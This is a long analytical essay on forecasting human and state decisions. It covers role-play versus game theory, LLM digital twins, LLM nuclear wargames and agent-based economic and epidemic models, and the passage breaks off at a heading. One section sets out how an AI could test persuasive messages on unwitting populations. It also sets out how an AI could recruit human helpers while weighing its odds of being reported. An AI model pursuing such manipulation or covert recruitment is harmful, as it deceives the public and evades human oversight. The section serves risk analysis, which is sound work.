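Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting how six real conflicts had ended. He ran role-plays of two of them and took the role-play results for the other four from Armstrong's work. In a typical session each player, usually a student, read a description of one role and stayed in character throughout, but could improvise. The players then read an account of the conflict, formed groups with one player for each role, and negotiated for up to about an hour. In a nurses' pay dispute, two players represented management, two represented the union and one was a mediator, whom the others had to accept if they hadn't settled within 30 minutes. At the end, players chose from a list of three to six options the one that matched their group's decision.

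Other volunteers read about the same conflicts and chose the option they thought most likely, without acting anything out. Green also sent the material to 558 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, and 21 of them returned forecasts. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

| Conflict | Random choice | Volunteers' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
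|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand financial support from a government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer proposes a joint commercial scheme | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players and team owners dispute revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| A steel company's managers decide whether to buy new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company's board decides what to do about a controversial drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
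| Nurses and hospital management dispute pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred, in case the earlier selection had put them at a disadvantage. Across eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research, 62% of 105 role-play forecasts were right, compared with 31% of 102 forecasts by 23 game theorists and 32% of 357 forecasts by students using their own judgement. Conflict experts who relied on judgement alone also got about a third right, while those who first listed similar past cases got 45% right.

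#### How much the tests prove

The list of options made the task easier because it always included the real decision, whereas a government facing a new crisis has to think of the possibilities itself. A list can also make a forecast look less accurate than it was. Only 29% of the role-plays of the artists' protest ended exactly as the real dispute did, with the government giving in, but 13 of the 14 groups chose that option or one close to it.

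The 105 role-play forecasts cover only eight conflicts, and eight is the sample size that matters. Every group playing a given conflict worked from the same description, so if the description left out something important, the groups would tend to go wrong together. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, calculates that if role-play and game theory were equally accurate, a result like that of the first six conflicts would have a probability of only 0.03. This is decent evidence that role-play did better, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

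Some reviewers of the first study objected that it had too few participants, and one said the sessions varied too much. Armstrong replies that a few experts are enough for an opinion survey and that most of the biases favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and could take as long as they liked. He is not a neutral judge, because much of the data came from his own experiments and he had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green answered the reviewers reasonably. He does, however, ask for someone who believes in game theory to repeat the tests.

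The study also tested game theorists more than game theory. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Five economics students rated how far the theorists' explanations applied game theory, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. Six of the theorists who declined to take part said game theory was the wrong tool for these problems.

#### Why acting might beat analysing

An analyst predicting a negotiation has to work out what the union will ask for, how management will respond, and how the union will respond to that. If a dispute has six such steps and the analyst predicts each correctly 80% of the time, the whole sequence will be right only 26% of the time. A role-player only has to decide what to do next, and the reply comes from another person who is also defending a position. Extra information probably doesn't explain role-play's success, since Armstrong and a colleague found that giving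 forecasters the role descriptions didn't improve their accuracy.

The drug company conflict fits this explanation. It was the only one of the six in which no opposing party took part in the role-play, and the only one in which the game theorists did best. When Armstrong leaves it out, random choice, volunteers' judgement and game theory all score about 28%, and role-play scores 61%. By the skill measure used earlier for weather forecasts, role-play then makes 46% fewer errors than random choice.

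Forecasters may still have trouble believing the result. Executives at a New Zealand electricity company role-played their competitors but ignored the outcome because the behaviour was so unlike what they expected. They later concluded that the role-play had been accurate.

Role-play has an advantage over the armed forces' combat models and rule books because the players already know how people react to an insult or a deadline, so nobody has to write it down. A program that replaced the players would need to have learned this from some source.

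### Language models as stand-ins for individuals

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for money, then repeated both two weeks later. A language model used what each participant had said to predict that person's answers to other questions. The figures below cover 150 questions from a standard survey of social attitudes. They come from the November 2026 version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5 for most predictions.

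| Basis of the prediction | Agreement with the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, politics and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

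The interviews and surveys closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer and people's own consistency. This is a fairer measure than dividing 72.8 by 79.5, which suggests that the model was 92% as good as the people themselves. A prediction from demographic facts scores 76% on that scale, although it hardly beats giving everyone the most common answer.

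That consistency is a benchmark, but a better model could exceed it by predicting people's answers more reliably than they repeat them. Suppose a woman answers "yes" to a question on nine days out of ten. Her answers on two different days will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

The interviews didn't improve predictions in the games, in which people chose how much money to share, entrust to others or contribute to a common pot. The average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographic facts alone, and 0.21 for people's own repeat choices. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money. This is discouraging for a strategist, because the games are more like decisions with something at stake than opinion surveys are.

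*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, using "digital twins", each a language model supplied with one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The twins were compared with the same people in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20. If both sets of answers follow a bell curve, twins with that correlation would rank about 56% of pairs of people in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. On a measure of accuracy based on the distance between a person's answer and the twin's, the twins scored 74.8%. Twins given only demographic facts scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

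As Peng and colleagues point out, Park's team reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across the questions each person answered. A model can score well on that measure by capturing preferences that nearly everyone shares. Peng and colleagues instead calculated correlations across people for each question, which measures only how well a twin predicts the ways its owner differs from everyone else. Someone trying to predict a particular opponent needs to know those differences.

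#### Too sensible to be human

Language models often give the textbook answer where people don't. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins built from the same collection of answers, which *Twin-2K-500* (2025) had published. In one well-known test question, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather do nothing than risk causing harm. For five of the models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused. In a guessing game where one option is always the better bet, every model chose it consistently, but only 30% of people did. Most of the models reproduced between five and seven of 16 known biases in human judgement, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, so this fault may shrink as models improve.

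All but one of the models showed the reverse of the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to persist with something because of what they have already put into it. Governments have often kept fighting for that reason, so a planner who relied on such twins would probably expect opponents to give up sooner than they really would.

#### Simulated meetings

Twins may be more useful when they interact, as Green's volunteers did. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built twins of 710 people from recordings of their video calls with strangers. They then had pairs of twins hold conversations and used these to predict how much the two real people had liked each other when they met. The correlation was 0.28, close to the 0.32 that the same model achieved by reading a transcript of the real call. The simulated conversations also improved predictions based on questionnaires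 and past ratings, whereas having the model read the two people's profiles without a conversation barely improved them.

The twins were much less accurate about individuals. Their task was in effect to pick which of the two people liked the other more, and they were right in only 53 to 54% of pairs, which could easily be luck.

### Why averages are easier to predict

Social scientists usually want to know a treatment effect, which is how much a change in the situation alters the average response. Suppose 40% of people support an air strike, and 55% do after reading that the enemy killed civilians. A simulation that puts support ten points too high in both cases will give 50% and 65%, but the effect of 15 points will still be right. Errors about individuals also tend to cancel out when averaged over many people. But the simulation doesn't identify which 15 people in 100 changed their minds,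 and even with a perfect forecast of the average, a planner would be unsure how any one person would respond.

The errors don't cancel if they differ between the two cases. A model that always gives the sensible answer is hardly affected by a misleading description, so it will miss the description's effect on people. A simulation can also match people's usual answers closely and still get the effect of a change wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point in its title.

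The best recent evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which tested models on economics experiments whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. The models received the experiments' public plans and forecast the effects directly, without simulating individual participants. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%.

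Most effects are small, however, and simply predicting the average effect found in the other papers gives a median error of 0.082, so GPT-6 Astra's skill was about 0.35. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly reliable, with wider ranges for the effects that proved harder to predict. These results support the claim that existing knowledge can replace some new experiments, at least for the kind of trials economists run.

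Data from past experiments can also improve the models. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before training.

#### Groups and networks

Leaders rarely decide alone, so *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated small groups making foreign-policy choices. It repeated three experiments that other researchers ran with people and published in 2022. These tested whether people take more risks to avoid losses, whether they see a deadly incident as deliberate, and whether they reject a proposal because it came from an adversary. The simulated groups had either equals or a leader with advisers.

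The effects had the same direction in simulated and human groups in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would match at least five of six about 11% of the time. The training data of the model, GPT-4o, may also have included accounts of the original experiments, and all three biases are well known. Zhu and colleagues recommend such simulations only for choosing which experiments to run with people, which is a sensible use.

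A simulation can also get the average right but individual behaviour wrong. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, simulated an experiment in which hundreds of people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. The researchers tried nine models and kept the one whose average came closest to the human result, so the match was partly due to that selection. In one version, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the simulated players in 29%. But the standard deviation between individuals was 17 percentage points for people and only 7 for the simulated players. A simulation with too few people at the extremes could badly mislead someone studying riots or mutinies, which a small minority can start.

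### Language models in crisis games

Language models have also played national leaders. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play out a 14-day crisis among eight invented countries. All the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive, and describing the other players differently had little effect on their choices.

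These models are now old, and their behaviour depended heavily on how researchers set up the game. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a similar game with another small model. Reducing the randomness of its output cut average escalation by 48%, and asking it to consider ways of reducing tension before each move cut escalation by 57%. Elbaum and Panter see this as encouraging for officials who want cautious advice, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to predict a real government, because nothing in the game shows which settings make the model behave like that government.

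*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

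Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 64% to 86% of its games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne compares the games mainly with theories of strategy, but this rough comparison with history suggests that the models simulate real leaders poorly.

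In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with business students in four exercises, on subjects including Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' between 17% and 33% of the time. The study doesn't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first, so it lacks a human baseline like the retest used by Park and colleagues.

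The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), doesn't compare models with people. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. When a model received the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect an understanding of North Korea's position or merely its reputation. Because the benchmark has no correct answers, it can't show which.

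None of these three studies checks a model's choices against decisions leaders made in a real crisis. Old crises would be a poor test because the models' training data includes how they ended. A fairer test would use Green's method on ongoing disputes, with models playing every role and the organisers sealing the forecasts until the disputes end.

#### When models play models

Elbaum and Panter expect planners to use language models because the models can run many more games than people can. But if the same model plays both sides in every game, all the runs share its faults, and staff officers may still find it hard to use their own experience to dispute the results of 10,000 simulated crises. In Payne's games, more runs would probably have produced more wins and losses but few concessions. An adviser who relied on those games might never tell a president that the other side could be ready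 to back down.

Officials could gradually stop using their own judgement without anyone deciding that they should. They might first let models list an opponent's options, then play the opponent, and finally play their own government as well. Human players make unrealistic behaviour in a simulation easier to notice, because they can say that no minister would act that way.

### Opponents who change course

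Unlike a storm, a general may change course in response to a forecast. Suppose an army can attack from the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one route. If the attacker chooses the north 70% of the time, a defender who knows this will guard the north and be right 70% of the time. An attacker who suspects this can choose by tossing a coin, and then studying the attacker's character won't help the defender be right more than half the time.

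If the northern route is much better, letting the coin decide risks giving up that advantage, and people who try to act randomly without a coin usually fall into patterns. Some predictions also remain accurate when the opponent knows about them. A government that has threatened to retaliate wants its enemies to expect retaliation, and a hungry garrison may have to surrender even if everyone knows it will. Prediction is least useful when an opponent gains from surprise and has several good options.

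Payne's games come closest to testing this. In games without a deadline, the models forecast one another fairly well, with average errors of 85 to 149 points on a scale from −95 (surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in these games and lost all four it played, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of those eight, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it did.

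GPT-5.2 never saw that forecast, so it wasn't reacting to it. The game shows how a forecast based on past behaviour can fail when the incentives change. The Go program KataGo failed in a similar way against an opponent trained only to beat it, which played in a style KataGo had not practised against.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Some decisions depend on facts that almost nobody knows. In 1974, French doctors found that the Shah of Iran had cancer, but the United States, his closest ally, learned of it only in 1979, after he had lost power. Analysts trying to understand his hesitation during the revolution didn't know about his illness, which may have mattered a great deal. A spy could in principle have found his medical records, but other influences on a leader's decisions leave no record to find, such as a doubt he never mentioned to anyone or an argument at breakfast.

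The same difficulty appears in much smaller decisions. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small models could predict a person's reply to a post, given up to 29 of that person's earlier replies. The models did poorly, which the paper attributes partly to outside events that influence people but leave no trace in the data. Larger models would probably do better, but they would still lack information about events such as a recent job loss.

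Green's volunteers faced less of this problem because somebody had already gathered the important facts about each conflict into a short description, often with the benefit of hindsight. A state considering a first strike might not know what an enemy president has privately told a submarine commander to do. Even if Green's 62% accuracy applied to such decisions, the state would still have a 38% chance of being wrong about whether the enemy would launch its missiles.

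### Influencing many people at once

Someone who wants to influence a whole population can ignore most of these problems. A message that persuades 2% of people will persuade 200,000 in a country of ten million, and the sender doesn't need to know who they are. Language models are also best at predicting average effects.

Forecasts like those Vivalt tested are still too rough to pick the best of several similar messages, because their typical error of 2.7 points is larger than many of the differences between such messages. A sender with a large audience can find the best one by experiment. Reliably detecting a difference of two points takes about 10,000 people per message, which is few for a social network. Such experiments are fast and cheap, and few participants would notice them. An AI could therefore use simulation to discard bad messages, then test the rest on real people.

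Similarly, an AI could recruit helpers without predicting anybody's answer. The nanotechnology scenario in *AGI Ruin* needs only one person willing to mix some proteins without asking why. If one person in a thousand would agree, the AI could approach people until it found one. The risk is that someone reports it first. The chance of a report before the first success is about 9% if one in 10,000 of the people it approaches would report it, and 91% if one in 100 would.

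## The forecasting record of agent-based models

People respond to one another as well as to a message, so adding up their separate responses may not give the message's effect on a population. Depositors who see a queue outside their bank may join it, so a rumour that frightens only a few people can empty the bank. Agent-based models are meant to capture such chain reactions by simulating many individuals who follow rules. Economists have used them to make forecasts that others can check, and the better forecasts have needed a lot of official data.

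### Building and running a model

Suppose a modeller wants to study a bank with 1,000 customers. Each customer is an agent with a balance and a rule that gives them a 1% chance of closing their account each week. The modeller can add an interaction between customers with a second rule: if more than 50 people closed their accounts last week, everyone else closes theirs too. The 1% and the 50 are parameters, and the opening balances are initial conditions. The program applies the rules to every customer, week by week.

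Who leaves in a given week is random, so each run produces a different history. Modellers repeat the run with new random numbers and report the average and the spread. If one run's growth forecast typically differs by 1 percentage point from the average over a very large number of runs, the mean of 12 runs typically differs by about 0.3 points and the mean of 500 runs by about 0.04.

*Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) describes how economists usually work with these models. They choose known patterns, write rules that might explain them, run the model many times, and check whether the patterns appear in the output. They then test policies in the model by changing a rule or a number, such as a tax rate.

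### The same past and different futures

A version of the bank in which customers ignore each other would produce the same record as one with the 50-person rule over any realistic period of observation. In both versions, new customers replace those who leave, about 10 people leave in a typical week, and the chance of more than 50 leaving is far below one in a quadrillion.

Two versions of an agent-based model can match the same record of quiet weeks even if only one has a rule that everyone leaves once 50 people have left in a single week. If a false rumour then makes 60 people leave in one week, the version without the rule predicts that about 10 people will leave the following week, while the version with it predicts that everyone will. A threshold of 100 or 500 would have matched the old record equally well, but with either number the rumour would not have triggered a mass departure. More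 data from quiet weeks can't show which version is right.

Many published models have parameters that are just as hard to estimate. Researchers ran 41 simulation models with known parameter values, then tested whether nine estimation methods could recover those values from the output. The most successful method gave the best estimate for only 77 of 226 recoverable parameters. Every method failed completely on at least one parameter that another method recovered, and choosing the right method helped much more than running four times as many simulations.

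Of the 21 agent-based models in that test, 10 had at least one parameter that no method could recover. In a model of the Anasazi, an ancient farming people of the American Southwest, a higher birth rate has much the same effect on the population as a longer fertile period, so fitting the model to the population record can't distinguish them. The test was also easier than real work because the data came from the model being fitted, and no model describes a real society exactly.

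### What counts as proof

Matching a known pattern is weak evidence that a model's rules are right. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) gives the example of a 1982 model by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in which firms compete and learn. It reproduces the historical paths of output, capital, labour and wages, but so do conventional growth models that work differently. Windrum and colleagues recommend requiring a model to match many patterns at once and checking its rules directly against evidence of how people behave.

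Ten years later, Fagiolo and colleagues reported that publishing standards required little more of models than qualitative agreement with known large-scale patterns. They also noted that the choice of which statistics to match is arbitrary and can change the estimated parameters. The choice of fit measure matters too. They described contests in which researchers generated data from a known process and then tried to pick it out of 9 or 12 candidates. Mean squared error, a standard measure of fit, identified the right one only 55 to 67% of the time.

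Forecasting researchers have a stricter standard. They divide the data into three parts: one to fit the model, one to choose between versions, and one used only once, for the final score. A genuine forecast also uses only information that was available on its stated date.

For years, agent-based modellers had little success by that standard. In 2009 Scott Moss, who builds such models himself, asked on the field's mailing list for one correct model-based forecast of a social policy's impact, made before the policy took effect. After a long discussion, nobody could name one.

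### Forecasting national economies

In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published a model of the Austrian economy. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) describes it as competitive with two standard tools at routine short-term forecasting: vector autoregression and the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. Vector autoregression projects several economic series forward from their own recent values. DSGE models, which central banks commonly use, usually represent households and firms as careful planners. Poledna also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so this is partly his own assessment.

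Poledna's model starts from the Austrian economy as official statistics record it in a given quarter, including GDP and the size of every industry. The full version has 8.8 million agents and originally needed a supercomputer. Meligrana and colleagues rewrote the software, and their version simulates about 8 million agents on an ordinary processor, 43 times as fast as the original code. It still needs as much data, including national accounts, business records and input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel carmakers buy.

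Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) later added more detail to this approach, including a housing market, in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, and tested both their model and Poledna's on 38 countries. Jaraiz (2026) instead removed nearly all the detail in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*. That model has about 2,000 workers, who organise themselves into roughly 340 firms, and it makes a forecast overnight on a desktop computer.

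| Model and test | Horizon | Compared with | Error in forecasting GDP | Official data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poledna's, Austria | Short term | Vector autoregression and DSGE models | Competitive | National accounts, input-output tables, business and census records |
| Poledna's, 38 countries | One quarter to three years | Simple autoregression | 3 to 12% larger | Similar data for each country |
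| Wiese and colleagues, 38 countries | One quarter to three years | Simple autoregression | 38 to 63% smaller | Input-output tables, quarterly accounts, taxes, interest rates, household surveys, company accounts |
| Jaraiz, Austria, five "normal" years | Next year | Always guessing 2% growth | 0.42 points, against 0.54 | One input-output table a year, the size of the workforce and a normal unemployment rate |
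| Jaraiz, Austria, all nine years | Next year | Always guessing 2% growth | 1.22 points, against about 0.84 | The same |

#### The 38-country test

The simple autoregression in this test predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's. Poledna's model was slightly worse than the autoregression at forecasting GDP and 12 to 22% worse at forecasting household spending, but about 30% better at forecasting investment. Its success in Austria therefore didn't carry over well to other countries, at least without recalibration.

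The new model had lower errors than the autoregression for all five quantities tested, at every horizon. It also beat Poledna's model in 33 of the 38 countries. Wiese and colleagues fitted seven parameters to data from before the test period, so the result is good evidence that agent-based models can forecast ordinary economic conditions.

It is less clear that the simulated interactions explain the model's accuracy. In every country, the best settings switched off three of the rules that make firms differ from one another. These rules covered a firm's own growth forecast and the effects of its own demand and costs on its prices. Firms relied instead on shared forecasts, which the program calculates from past data. Some of the model's accuracy may come from those forecasts, which resemble the statistical methods it is compared with.

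The scores are also little evidence of how the model would perform in a disaster. Wiese and colleagues report the median error over countries and starting dates because outliers don't affect it. For the same reason, the score would barely change if a tenth of the forecasts were catastrophically wrong. The forecasts started between 2013 and 2017, so only the latest three-year ones reached the pandemic. A finance ministry might be happy with a model that is usually close, but crisis planners need to know about its worst errors.

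#### One table a year

Jaraiz's model is the closest example of using a little data and a lot of computing in place of a statistical office. It takes the input-output table for one year, lets simulated firms start up and go bankrupt until the simulated economy resembles the table, then runs for 12 more simulated months to predict the following year's growth. It has no parameters estimated from past data.

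The average error of 0.42 points in the five normal years gives a skill of about 0.22 against always guessing 2%. But revisions to official statistics can matter as much as that advantage. The 2% guess misses by only 0.40 points in the same five years when measured against a second set of Austrian growth figures listed in the paper.

The four excluded years, 2012 to 2015, fell during the euro crisis and its aftermath. Jaraiz argues that the model shows what the economy would have done without outside shocks, but a forecaster in 2011 couldn't have known to leave those years out. Over all nine years, the model did worse than the 2% guess. No one could have made these forecasts in time either, because Eurostat publishes the tables about two years after the year they describe.

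The model's forecasts for Germany, a harder test, were too high in all nine years, by an average of 3.7 points. Jaraiz reasonably suggests that a table of one country's economy can't show whether foreigners will keep buying its exports, and proposes simulating the trading partners too. Jaraiz also names a disturbance for nearly every year, from the arrival of refugees to a new emissions test for cars, but explaining every miss this way would mean that no forecast could count against the model.

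Extra data can make forecasts more accurate. Over the same nine years in Austria, a version of Poledna's model had an average error of 0.51 points, less than half of Jaraiz's 1.22. But that version made conditional forecasts, meaning the modellers supplied some outside quantities, so its task was easier. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had an average error of 0.79 points without that help.

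All three models rely on statistics that open governments collect and publish. North Korea publishes almost none of them. Someone simulating a secretive opponent's economy would have to guess many of the inputs.

### Forecasting an epidemic

The COVID-19 pandemic produced the largest public test of epidemic forecasts. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from more than 90 research teams before the outcomes were known. Many teams used mechanistic models, which calculate how infection passes from infected to susceptible people. Most of these models divided the population into large groups, and few simulated individuals, so the hub's results are limited evidence of how well agent-based models forecast.

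Estee Cramer and colleagues compared 27 of the models with a simple baseline that held weekly deaths at their latest level. About two thirds of the models were more accurate than the baseline. The best and most consistent forecasts came from combining many models, whose errors partly cancelled out. Errors grew the further ahead the models forecast, and at 20 weeks they were three to five times as large as at one week.

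Deaths are easier to forecast than infections because people usually die weeks after they catch the disease, so deaths can be predicted largely from recent case counts. Forecasts of new cases lack that advantage, and they did worst when the epidemic was changing quickly, as new variants spread and people became more or less cautious. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed a warning, the ranges that should have contained the actual number of cases 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

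In March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London used what became the best-known individual-based simulation of the pandemic to estimate that about 2.2 million Americans would die if governments imposed no controls and people didn't change their behaviour. Within days, governments imposed controls and people changed their behaviour, so nobody can check the estimate against the real death toll, though it may have helped persuade governments to act.

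### Replacing the rules with language models

Writing realistic rules for thousands of people is hard, so some researchers now let language models make the agents' decisions. Language models predict individuals poorly, as the digital twins showed, but their errors may partly cancel out in a crowd. Two projects in 2026 tested such simulations on data from after the calibration period.

*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates moved around during the pandemic. A language model played ten invented residents. It received the date and the strictness of the government's rules, then estimated how likely each resident was to go to work, to a shop or elsewhere. The researchers scaled these estimates to match phone-location data from the pandemic's first year, then predicted movement on ten dates from October 2021 onwards.

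| Type of place | Error of a standard statistical model | Error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and leisure | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

The simulation's average error was 20.7% lower than the statistical model's, but the whole advantage came from workplaces, where the statistical model's error was so large that it had plainly failed. Without workplaces, the simulation's average error was 18% higher. Much of the simulation's accuracy also came from real data, since its average error was 78.3 before the researchers scaled its answers. Koaik and colleagues list "same as yesterday" as another comparison but give no score for it.

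The scaling step used no data from the test dates, but the language model's training data probably covered them. Google released the model in 2025, so that data almost certainly included accounts of how people behaved in 2021. The model would not have this advantage in the next pandemic.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) used a more surprising test period. It simulated 195 public Telegram channels, using posts from March to May 2025 to set up each one. It then compared the simulation with the real channels from June to August, which included the 12-day war between Iran and Israel. On the first day of the war, the channels posted ten times as many messages about the conflict as on a typical day.

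The correlation between simulated and real daily activity was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for statistical baselines. The simulated channels reacted to the war without being instructed to, but they underestimated the surge in activity. The correlation could still be high because it measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of their scale. A simulation that produced exactly half the real number of messages every day would have a correlation of 1.

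The simulated channels' posts were also about 40 times as similar in meaning to one another as real posts were. As in the cooperation experiment, which had too few extreme players, the simulation matched an average much better than the variety of human behaviour.

### Policies and attacks nobody has tried

A forecast of next quarter's growth relies mostly on things staying as they are. Most people keep their jobs and most firms keep their customers, so errors in the model's rules for unusual situations hardly matter. A new policy or an attack can create those situations. In the bank example, the forecast for an ordinary week is equally good with or without the 50-person rule, but the forecast for a week with a rumour depends entirely on it.

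People also change their decision rules when circumstances change. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. Agent-based modellers hope to avoid this problem by describing how people make decisions, but this works only if their agents adjust as real people do.

In April 2022, soon after Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia, the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by about 1 or 2%, so the forecast was off by roughly 7 points. The IMF's usual error for advanced economies a year ahead is about 1.3 points, according to Jaraiz. The IMF wasn't using an agent-based model. Its forecasters knew about the sanctions but had to guess how Russia's central bank, firms and oil customers would respond.

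It is hard to check what a policy did, even after it has been carried out. Windrum and colleagues ask whether the personal computer market would have developed in much the same way if IBM had never entered it. Only one history happened, and nobody knows whether it was typical. A modeller can simulate the market without IBM a thousand times but has no real data from such a market to compare the results with.

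In their survey of the field, Robert Axtell and J. Doyne Farmer, who have worked on agent-based models for decades, argue that the models are useful beyond forecasting, both for explaining how individual behaviour produces large-scale results and for comparing policies before anyone adopts one. This is a good defence of many models, but a comparison can also be wrong if the model misrepresents how people respond to each other. For example, a government guarantee of deposits achieves almost nothing if customers ignore each other, but it could prevent a collapse if they would otherwise copy each other.

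An official can still use both versions of the bank. If the guarantee is cheap, it is worth having even if nobody knows which version is right. Someone who wants to cause a run is in a worse position, because the plan works only if customers copy each other and the rumour frightens enough of them to start one. The attacker could test this by spreading the rumour, but a failed attempt might lead the government to introduce the guarantee.

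## Nuclear weapons and fusion: simulation in place of tests

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992, bringing its total to 1,054 by the official count. Since then it has relied on simulation and smaller experiments to judge whether its warheads would still work. Most of the results are secret, so outsiders can't check how good the simulations are. But the same weapons laboratories used related codes to plan fusion experiments with a giant laser in California, and anyone can compare the codes' forecasts with the results.

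### Looking after warheads that worked

The Department of Energy set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to make up for the end of nuclear testing, according to a 2006 account by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) now runs the program.

The programme began with warhead designs that had already exploded successfully, so the laboratories didn't have to work out from physics alone whether they would go off. They only had to judge whether a warhead would still work after its materials had aged and some of its parts had been replaced with ones from new factories. These questions usually concern conditions close to ones that have already been measured.

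Even so, experiments continue. In "subcritical" experiments, scientists use explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The armed forces also fly test assemblies that can't produce a nuclear explosion. NNSA requested $27.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal 2027, much of it for production. The GAO noted in 2026 that many of NNSA's research facilities are decades old.

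Full tests never proved reliability by themselves either. If a design worked in all ten of its tests, the results alone would rule out only failure rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. Designers always had to rely on their understanding of how a warhead works, and they used tests to correct that understanding when it was wrong.

According to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, the laboratories report every year how well they expect each warhead to perform and whether they recommend a return to testing. The laboratories have not yet asked for a test. This is some evidence that the programme works, but the people making the judgement also run the simulation codes, and there has been no US nuclear test since 1992 that could have shown they were wrong.

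### Margins and uncertainties

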